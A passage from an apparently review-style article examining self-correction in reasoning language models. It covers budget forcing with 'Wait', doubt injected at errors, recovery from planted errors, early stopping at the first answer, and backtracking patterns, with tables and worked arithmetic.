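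The paper follows 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions. One question says that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are. The model first spreads its probability over the four options, then leans towards "fish", and then switches to the correct answer, "echinoderm". It made a lasting switch of this kind in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, it moved away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 25% that the paper takes as chance.

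The new answer was right in 52% of switches. If the reported accuracy advantage of 34% is relative, cases without a switch were right about 39% of the time. With the question and right answer held fixed, the model took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question.

Banning "wait" would not affect the search Huginn does in its loop before writing, and an answer without written backtracking would not be evidence that a model like Huginn had reached it directly. Ordinary reasoning models don't have this loop, and nothing here shows that they revise their answers in the same way before writing.

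## Adding "wait" or a planted error to a trace

Some researchers do the opposite of suppression by adding "wait" to a trace and measuring whether the extra check raises accuracy. Others put a mistake into the trace and count how often the model recovers. They then know that a correction is needed, whereas suppression may remove checks that the model didn't need.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, the best-known way of adding "wait", in *s1*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, a program replaced the end marker with "Wait" to make it continue. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The gains levelled off when they added the word repeatedly, and too many repetitions could send the model into a loop.

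Later work was less favourable. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting several models to keep thinking raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. They attribute the early rise to more varied answers rather than better reasoning. If a model's answers cluster around a wrong value, spreading them out makes some of them correct, but spreading them further makes the model less precise. Spending the same number of tokens on several independent attempts and taking a majority vote worked better. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) found that a model may switch back and forth between solutions when "Wait" is appended repeatedly.

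A simple model shows how switching limits the benefit. Suppose each added "Wait" turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *r* and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *d*. If accuracy was *a* before, it is now

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Repeatedly adding "Wait" moves accuracy towards *r*/(*r* + *d*), wherever it started. With invented values of 10% for *r* and 5% for *d*, the limit is 66.7%. A model that starts at 50% gains 2.5 points from its first "Wait", while one that starts at 80% loses 2 points. Adding "Wait" can therefore raise accuracy on hard problems and lower it on easy ones. Accuracy can rise and then fall on the same problems only if the rates differ between problems or change as more are added. For example, the first "Wait" might fix the mistakes that are easy to find, so that later ones mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

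### Where "wait" comes from and what it signals

An added "wait" can help only if the model has learned to follow the word with a useful check. Kou and colleagues found that the open model OLMo-3 used "wait" at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining, but 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Human annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled uses from the later stage to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from the earlier one. Some newer base models also use the word before any training specifically for reasoning. All four Qwen3.5 base models in the study wrote it about one to two times per thousand tokens.

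Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve the habit of writing "wait". The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hardly used the word, on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with it. The model then wrote "wait" 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared from finished responses when the researchers repeated the experiment with a longer length limit. This is evidence against the explanation that the model dropped "wait" only because it learned to write less, which was plausible because nearly half of its responses had been hitting the original limit before reinforcement learning. In the example traces, "wait" only opened sentences, so the model may have dropped it because it did little to help produce correct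 answers.

The training recipe also affects how often a model uses "wait". The released version of OLMo-3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning came to use it much more often. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own recipe, the rate stayed about the same or fell slightly.

To test whether "wait" is connected to real errors, researchers prepared pairs of trace prefixes. One prefix in each pair contained only correct steps, and the other was a copy with one arithmetic error added. The researchers then checked whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

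| OLMo-3 model | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" with no error | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The last column measures how well the word separates the two cases:

*d*′ = *z*(rate after an error) − *z*(rate with no error)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *d*′ is zero if the model writes "wait" equally often in both cases. Reinforcement learning strengthened the link between the word and errors, although Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite. False alarms also became more common. The link changed little in OLMo-3 models that had trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning.

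This is better evidence than frequency alone that "wait" serves some function. But most uses may be false alarms. Suppose one step in 20 contains an error. In 1,000 steps, the trained model would write "wait" after about 37 of the 50 wrong steps and 241 of the 950 right ones, so only 13% of its "waits" would follow an error. Before reinforcement learning, the figure would be 11%.

### Inserting "wait" after a correct step

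In the same study, Kou and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the word "wait" itself. They took 300 points where the reasoning was correct and the model had continued without revising anything. At each point they inserted "Wait," or another opening such as "Hold on," or the neutral "Next,". A language model that was not shown the inserted text then judged whether the following three sentences revised the correct step.

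According to this judge, OLMo-3 revised the step in 20.8% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,". A second judge also found more revision after "Wait," than after "Next,", but the difference for the trained model was 6.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the first judge.

The researchers had also planned a measurement that needed no judge, in which a program checked whether the continuation restated the last calculated quantity with a different value. This happened 1.2 percentage points less often after "Wait," than after "Next," (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 2.0), so there was no sign on this measure that the word made a difference.

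Both results could be right. After "Wait,", a model might write "is that correct?", repeat the calculation and get the same number. A judge could count that as revision even though no value had changed. This would also match ordinary traces, where many reflections only confirm earlier work.

However, the program failed validation, so its result can't support this explanation. Another language model confirmed only 5 of 50 cases in which the program had reported a changed value. The program also missed all 19 of the judge's revisions that this model classified as real changes of value. The first judge was also unreliable, finding only 27% of the revisions that human annotators had identified in a sample of 40 continuations. Kou and colleagues therefore call the insertion test inconclusive. Inserting "Wait," probably leads to more reconsideration, but the size of the effect and how often it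 changes the result are unknown.

The judge's errors also matter for other research on backtracking, because much of it relies on language models to label the steps. In a separate sample of 60 sentences, revision fell from 26.0% of sentences to 12.9% over the course of reinforcement learning according to the first judge's labels, but rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the human labels.

### Injecting doubt at a real error

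Adding "wait" everywhere can't show how well a model repairs mistakes, because many traces contain no mistakes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, added expressions of doubt at a model's first error. The study used four instruction-following models, not reasoning models. They solved school and competition mathematics problems in numbered steps, and after each step rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far.

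Theron kept problems that a model solved only some of the time, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each trace. The models' confidence gave almost no indication of these errors. Their average confidence in the wrong step was between 95% and 100%. Confidence in the whole solution dropped by at least 10 points in 8.7% of Llama's errors and at most 1.6% of the other models' errors.

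Theron then cut traces just after the wrong step, replaced both confidence ratings with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. In another version, the original ratings stayed and a sentence told the model that the step was probably wrong, beginning "Wait, I think". As a control, Theron also changed the ratings after correct steps. These are the percentages of continuations that reached the right answer:

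| Model | Wrong step, 95% rating | Wrong step, 10% rating | Wrong step, "Wait" sentence | Right step, 95% rating | Right step, 10% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Low ratings helped every model recover from errors, but they also led every model to abandon some correct solutions. The Phi-4 figures for wrong steps come from only 25 prefixes. The "Wait" sentence helped models recover more than low ratings did, but it also pointed to the step that might be wrong, whereas budget forcing adds only the word "Wait".

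Whether injected doubt pays off therefore depends on how often it lands on a real error. If a share π of the chosen steps is wrong, the average change in accuracy is

π × (gain on wrong steps) − (1 − π) × (loss on right steps)

This is positive when π is greater than loss / (gain + loss). For Llama, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss is 13.0, so at least 56% of the chosen steps must be wrong. The thresholds are 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. A program that injected doubt after random steps would fall well short of these thresholds on most problems. The same trade-off applies to budget forcing, which adds "Wait" at the end of a trace whether or not the answer is wrong.

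It is also much easier to make a model backtrack than to make it correct its error. In a further version of the experiment, Theron instructed the models to re-examine their work whenever the rating fell below 50%. Llama then backtracked in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps, but only 32.5% reached the right answer. It backtracked almost as often after correct steps (91.7%), and accuracy fell by 22.8 points.

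Theron concludes that detecting errors is the main obstacle to self-correction. The results partly support this, since all four models did better with a warning. But most continuations failed even when the warning identified the step with the error, so fixing errors was a serious obstacle too.

### How reasoning models recover from planted errors

Reasoning models seem to be better at detecting errors. Von Recum and colleagues tested several of them on BIG-Bench Mistake, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a worked solution. On multistep arithmetic, QwQ-32B found it in 90.3% of cases, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4. The gap was smaller on word sorting, where QwQ-32B scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 35.0%. Some distilled reasoning models did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction.

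They also planted errors in the traces of the nine models from their rewording test. They cut each trace as before, but this time had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct add a plausible but wrong step before the reasoning model continued. In the hardest version, they added up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. These are some of the accuracies on logic problems, in per cent:

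| Model | One wrong step | Three wrong steps | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 48.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 89.4 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.1 |

The stronger models recovered almost every time, but the test was easy. All nine models had already solved every problem, so few of the problems were near the limit of the stronger models' abilities. Some of the planted steps may also have been right. In the problem the paper uses to illustrate a wrong step, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number *N* gives a number that is 12 less than 9*N*. The supposedly wrong step is that the new number is 500 + *N* and is 12 less than 9*N*, which correctly restates the problem.

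The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After most kinds of disruption, sentences that questioned the earlier reasoning became more common, then returned to their normal frequency within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in right answers. Adding "Wait" directly after a planted wrong step raised the share of problems that the models solved in most continuations by less than one percentage point, since they nearly always recovered anyway. Adding it after the start of an unrelated train of thought helped much more, raising the share by 20.5 percentage points when the disruption came in the first 10% of the trace. The word therefore seems most useful when a model would otherwise continue in the wrong direction.

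The model that continues the trace also matters more than the one that started it. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it took over a trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model after such a disruption. The small model solved 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, only slightly more than the 65.3% it solved on its own traces.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, included models without training in long reasoning. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced an error, for example by changing "1.5" to "15" or "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model completed the solution. They compared the results with ordinary attempts (accuracy in per cent):

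| Model | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, error | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

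The two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, lost the least accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems. R1 recovered nearly every time, while the three smallest models almost always failed. Llama and Qwen had no special training in long reasoning but still solved over 40% of GSM8K problems after an error, sometimes by writing "Wait a minute" and checking. This agrees with other evidence that models can self-correct before reasoning training strengthens the ability.

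The comparison somewhat favours R1. Its traces are much longer than an ordinary model's solutions, so by the 100th token it had probably settled less of its solution and had more room left to catch the mistake. Silver and colleagues also accessed the models through outside services and couldn't be certain that all of them made the model continue from the altered text.

QwQ depended heavily on the style of the opening. Its accuracy on GSM8K after an error was 66.4% with its own opening, but 24.0% when another model wrote the first 100 tokens. R1 was much less affected, at 87.0%. Silver and colleagues observed that QwQ often failed to start its usual checking after text in an unfamiliar style. QwQ's drop is similar to the loss that von Recum and colleagues found when they reworded the beginning of a trace. A reflective opening may help partly because it leads the model to check its work later.

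### Ignoring an error, correcting it or following it

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without correcting the error in writing. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that had led to right answers, altered one step, removed everything after it, and had the model continue. They distinguish three outcomes. In bypass, the model carries on correctly as if the error weren't there. In self-correction, it points out the error and fixes it. In error propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer.

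Their largest test used Gemma-2-9B, another model without special reasoning training, and 21,238 continuations. A language model classified 45% as bypass, 27% as self-correction and 28% as error propagation. The 27% is not a firm figure. When the researchers changed the judge's instructions, the share of bypass among the recovered continuations ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed closely with each other and put many of the judge's self-corrections under bypass. They agreed completely on which cases were error propagation, so those rates are more reliable:

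| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Gemma and Llama followed planted errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. On grade-school problems, Gemma usually reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step, so it didn't need a visible correction.

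The datasets differ in more than difficulty, and the figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high. Human annotators found propagation in 24% of a random sample of its cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in both GSM8K problems and BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 3.9% of the errors in GSM8K and 64.5% in the multistep arithmetic. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

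The distilled R1 model followed far fewer errors, which fits von Recum and colleagues' results for reasoning models. However, Jia and Mu altered the solution the model writes after its reasoning trace, not the trace itself. The model had already worked through the problem by then, which may have made the errors easier to ignore.

Recovery rates also depend strongly on how researchers plant the error. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer after about 96% of the errors Jia and Mu planted, while the larger Gemma 2 27B did so after only 12% of those Silver and colleagues planted. Jia and Mu kept only problems the model had solved, and placed their errors a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the solution. Silver and colleagues changed the opening, sometimes by misstating the question. Across Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma followed 33.5% of the early errors and 22.5% of the late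 ones, so position explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

### A wrong start

Errors at the beginning may be especially harmful to accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 and 2025. They kept the 38 problems that the model sometimes solved and had it answer from the first step of each trace alone. When that answer was right, the final answer after the full trace was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% when it was wrong.

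This 40-point gap is a correlation, and problem difficulty may explain part of it. A first step is more likely to give the right answer on an easy problem. The gap remained within three broad levels of difficulty, but problems still varied within each level. The first step may also have been unfinished rather than wrong. In either case, the later reasoning contributed a lot, because the model still reached the right answer in two-fifths of the traces where the first step was not enough.

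A second experiment changed the first step directly. Liao and colleagues took the final explanation from a correct response, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new trace. In one version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then added "Alternatively" to prompt the model to try another approach, and let it continue. With the wrong number, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 100% to 85.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version, and from 100% to 78.7% for the largest Qwen3 model.

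These drops exaggerate the harm, because the model in the comparison was given an almost complete correct solution. A fresh attempt with no explanation would be a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't give one. Still, 28.5% is a low score on problems for which the researchers started with a correct response. Inviting a small model to try another route evidently doesn't help it recover from a wrong number.

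Large reasoning models can also be misled when the altered reasoning is in the prompt. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, changed one digit of the result in its trace, and gave the trace back to R1 as its "previous thought". R1 worked through the multiplication again. The correct sum in its final addition was 159,973,388,714,262, but R1 wrote 159,973,389,714,262, matching the altered digit. On six word problems, R1 and two other models adopted the altered results completely, while OpenAI's o3-mini resisted them. Six problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the multiplication shows that a model can repeat a calculation without really checking it.

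Planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than its own, which affects all of these recovery rates. A model makes its own mistakes because it assigns them a relatively high probability, whereas an error inserted from another model may look out of place. In Theron's experiment, which used natural errors, the four models reached the right answer in 3.0% to 21.4% of continuations when the confidence ratings were left unchanged. These experiments give no comparable figure for large reasoning models, so the near-perfect recovery of those models from planted errors may overstate how often they catch their own.

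### Small on average, large where it matters

The value of self-correction depends on how many traces contain an error that the model could correct. Let *e* be the share of traces with such an error, and *r* the share of those traces that the model repairs. If the model can't reach the right answer without the repair, removing self-correction lowers average accuracy by *e* × *r*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of traces contain a correctable error and that the model repairs half of them. In 1,000 traces, 50 contain such an error, and 25 of those reach the right answer because of the repair. Without self-correction, accuracy would fall by 2.5 percentage points overall, but from 50% to zero on the 50 traces with an error.

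| Invented set of 1,000 traces | Right answers lost | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 traces | 25 | 2.5 points |
| The 50 traces with a correctable error | 25 | 50 points |
| The other 950 traces | 0 | 0 points |

In the AIME tests of the ban on "wait", which had 150 answers each, a loss of 2.5 points is about four answers, which is within the range of chance. The results of banning "wait" in models trained by reinforcement learning are therefore compatible with self-correction being essential in a small share of traces.

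Unnecessary checks can hide the loss as well. If self-correction also spoils a share *d* of the remaining traces, its net benefit is

*e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *d*

In the example, spoiling 1% of the other 950 traces would lose 9.5 right answers and reduce the benefit from 2.5 percentage points to 1.55. At about 2.6%, average accuracy would not improve, even though self-correction still corrected half of the traces that needed it.

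Self-correction matters more on harder problems because errors are more common. If 40% of traces contained a correctable error and the model still repaired half of them, removing self-correction would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. But Jia and Mu's results suggest that the repair rate may fall as problems get harder, so the loss may not grow in proportion to the number of errors.

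## Stopping at the first answer

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have reached an answer. A program can end the trace at the first answer to test whether the later checks improve accuracy. Where it cuts doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the hindsight problem doesn't arise. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain from the reasoning after their first answer, and what happens when that reasoning is missing from training data.

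### Finding the candidate answers

Kang and colleagues numbered the lines of each trace and gave it, along with the problem, to GPT-OSS-120B, which listed every line that stated an answer or was one trivial step away from one. For example, if the result has the form *m*√*n* and the problem asks for *m* + *n*, a line that reaches 36√2 counts as the answer 38. A separate program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong. Human annotators checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94%.

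In this study, a reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. Kang and colleagues sort reflections into five types:

- Right to right: the model repeats a right answer.
- Wrong to the same wrong answer: the model repeats its mistake.
- Wrong to a different wrong answer.
- Wrong to right: the reflection is corrective.
- Right to wrong: the model abandons a right answer.

They call the first two types confirmatory, because the answer stays the same.

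The candidate answers in the rectangle trace are 13−5i, 9+10i, 9+11i and 9+11i again. The first reflection replaces one wrong answer with another, the second is corrective and the third is confirmatory. Stopping at the first candidate would give a wrong answer. But if the solver had tested the corner before calculating a vertex, the same backtrack would have come before any candidate answer, and the method would not have counted it.

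### How often later checks change the answer

The researchers tested eight models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters, four trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation. Each wrote 3,427 traces on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, 83 AMC problems, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%. These are averages over the five benchmarks:

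| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 5,061 | 894 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3,763 | 1,005 |
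| Magistral-Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 89.1 | 90.6 | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by about 1.5 to 3.5 points. Kang and colleagues report that this later reasoning used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, although the averages in the table give 15% to 41%.

Other studies find that models mostly repeat themselves at this stage. According to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), about 87% of traces from three 32-billion-parameter models contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace. Pushing the models' internal activity towards higher confidence from the start shortened the traces, with comparable accuracy. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers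 by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

However, the corrective share is a poor measure of how much the checks help. A model can correct only a wrong answer, and most first answers were right. If a model corrects its answer once and then confirms the new one seven times, only one reflection in eight is corrective, even though that reflection fixed the answer. On MATH-500, 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers were wrong, compared with 2.6% of its final answers, so later reasoning removed two-thirds of the errors. On the harder AIME 2025, the error rate fell only from 32.1% to 29.2%.

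Some of these corrections may not be real, since about 6% of the extracted candidates were faulty. A line that looks like an answer may contain only part of one, which the model then completes.

### What early stopping costs

Kang and colleagues next stopped Qwen3-8B while it was reasoning. A small model trained to recognise candidate answers read each new sentence, and a program ended the reasoning when this model found the first candidate. In a second version, another small model read only the problem and predicted whether reflection was likely to correct the answer. If so, the program waited for the third candidate before ending the reasoning.

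| Benchmark | Normal accuracy (%) | Stop at first (%) | Stop at first or third (%) | Normal tokens | Tokens, first | Tokens, first or third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 18,962 | 13,517 | 14,869 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 22,998 | 17,664 | 18,014 |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 13,279 | 8,432 | 8,756 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 5,755 | 2,912 | 3,593 |
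| OlympiadBench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 14,633 | 10,479 | 11,835 |
| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 15,125 | 10,601 | 11,414 |

Stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The second version saved 24.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The 3.8-point loss meant a quarter more wrong answers on average, and more than twice as many on MATH-500, though Kang and colleagues call the loss modest. With stricter or looser settings, the method could save 12.0% of tokens with a loss of one point, or 40.7% with a loss of 8.1 points.

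On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 94.4% when stopped at the first answer, but only 92.2% of its first candidate answers were right in the earlier analysis. Either the small model sometimes missed the first candidate and stopped the trace later, or some first candidates were unfinished answers that Qwen3-8B completed when it had to respond. If the second explanation is right, the earlier analysis overstates how often reflection corrects a real mistake.

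Early stopping also leaves all backtracking before the first answer in place. A model can try five approaches, abandon four and still have its first answer counted as correct. Across the eight models, the part of the trace before the first answer made up 69% to 90% of the tokens on AIME 2025, compared with 37% to 75% on the easier MATH-500. Qwen3-8B proposed an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, so it rechecked its answers more on the easier problems. Backtracking before the first answer could therefore help a lot even though later checks add little. The Failed-Step Fraction, unlike early stopping, takes into account abandoned steps anywhere in the trace.

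### More reflection in the training data

If checks after the first answer rarely change it, a model might learn just as well from traces without them. To test this, Kang and colleagues collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut copies of each trace at each of the first six candidate answers and had the model that wrote the trace write a final response from each cut. They then reduced the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each. The set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions, and the one cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

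Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on these sets. With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models trained on six candidates per trace scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. But 3.75 points of this gain came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 from later corrections. With R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, 2.65 from first answers and 1.15 from corrections.

Reflection after the answer can therefore be useful training material even if it seldom changes the answer in the trace, which is a reason to be cautious about removing it from training data. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the model several ways to solve the same problem. But the traces with six candidates were also twice as long on average, at about 8,200 tokens compared with 4,100, so the effect of reflection is hard to separate from that of length, as in the *OpenThoughts* experiment.

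Training on successful corrections did not teach the models to correct themselves more often. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another in which every candidate answer was right. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen, with no clear trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right only 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the mix.

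Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy mainly by improving the first answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. The models may have learned to backtrack better before their first answer, and these figures would count that as an increase in first-answer accuracy.

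### Accuracy along the trace

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) studied what happens before a model states an answer. They cut reasoning traces after each tenth of their length and made the model choose an answer immediately. They tested three Qwen3 and two GPT-OSS models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

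On GPQA Diamond, the models scored 30.8% to 42.3% with no trace and 49.0% to 73.1% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 40.4% to 50.4% without the trace and 61.1% to 79.4% with it. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, so cutting every trace at a fixed fraction would lose many right answers. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains, since random tokens of the same length made little difference and traces from other questions changed accuracy by between −18.4 and +3.0 points.

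On GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of answers were right in the test with no trace but wrong in the test with the full trace, as were 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro. Ballon and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning occasionally leads models to wrong answers on harder questions.

Lucky guesses could produce similar figures. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options when it has no trace, and is right 60% of the time after reasoning. Then 25% × 40%, or 10%, of its answers would change from right to wrong even if reasoning never misled it. With ten options and a final accuracy of 70%, the figure would be 10% × 30%, or 3%. For one model, Qwen3-8B, formatting also contributed. It often wrote its answer in a box near the end of the trace, which made it more likely to choose option A when it had to give a single letter.

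### Early and late backtracks

The value of a backtrack may also depend on when it happens. Rezazadeh and Davoodi had Qwen3-8B solve 60 AIME problems 100 times each. The same model, with its reasoning switched off, then went through the traces and gave each line a backtracking score from 0 to 100. Rezazadeh and Davoodi counted a line as a backtrack if its score passed a threshold, and grouped backtracks no more than 500 words apart. A burst is a group of at least two. With thresholds between 20 and 40, they found:

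| | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, right | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a backtrack | 93–96% | over 99% | 94–96% | over 99% |
| Median position of first backtrack (words) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 2,500 |
| Average number of bursts | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |
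| Median length (words) | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |

Almost every correct trace contained a backtrack, and the first one came earlier than in wrong traces, so an early backtrack is not a sign of failure. Wrong traces had more bursts of backtracking and were still backtracking near the end. The differences went in the same direction in 11 other combinations of model and benchmark, although they were weaker on GPQA Diamond.

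Much of the difference in the number of bursts comes from length. Dividing the median length by the average number of bursts gives roughly one burst per 3,000 words in all four columns. Length is less able to explain the difference in the last twentieth, which compares the share of lines that backtrack. But a model that hasn't found an answer may still be searching at that point, when a model that has found the answer is usually confirming it. The comparison also pools easy and hard problems.

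The early pattern of backtracks did little to identify traces that would fail. Rezazadeh and Davoodi built a filter that used only the text so far. After 2,000 words, it discarded 22% of AIME 2024 traces and 27% of AIME 2025 traces. Accuracy on the rest was 73.5% and 64.5%, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% with no filter. After 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4% and 69.3%, but discarding all traces longer than 12,000 words raised it slightly more, to 80.6% and 71.7%.

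### Useful and wasteful "waits" in one trace

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tried to separate useful reflection from waste word by word. They start from the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token it wrote, ℓₜ, and compare it with the rest of the response:

score of token *t* = (ℓₜ − mean of ℓ) / (standard deviation of ℓ)

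A positive score means that the model was surer of this token than of its average token. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the measure with a trace in which Qwen3-4B correctly calculates 7/30 @ 10/21 = 49, where the problem defines *m*/*n* @ *p*/*q* as *m* × *p* × (*q*/*n*). The model writes "wait" 17 times, and the researchers compare four of these:

| Position (token) | Score | Researchers' description | Their verdict |
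|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | +0.47 | Discovers a misreading | Productive |
| 103 | +0.22 | Mild self-correction | Productive |
| 575 | −3.87 | Deep confusion | Wasteful |
| 1,273 | −4.13 | Questions a confirmed step again | Wasteful |

The trace gives little support for calling the first two "wait"s productive. The model has already copied the formula correctly before the first one, and it copies the same formula again after both. The last "wait" is more clearly wasteful, since the model has already found and checked 49 and then spends about 700 more tokens on it. The example shows how a model can drift into pointless checking, but neither early "wait" repairs an error.

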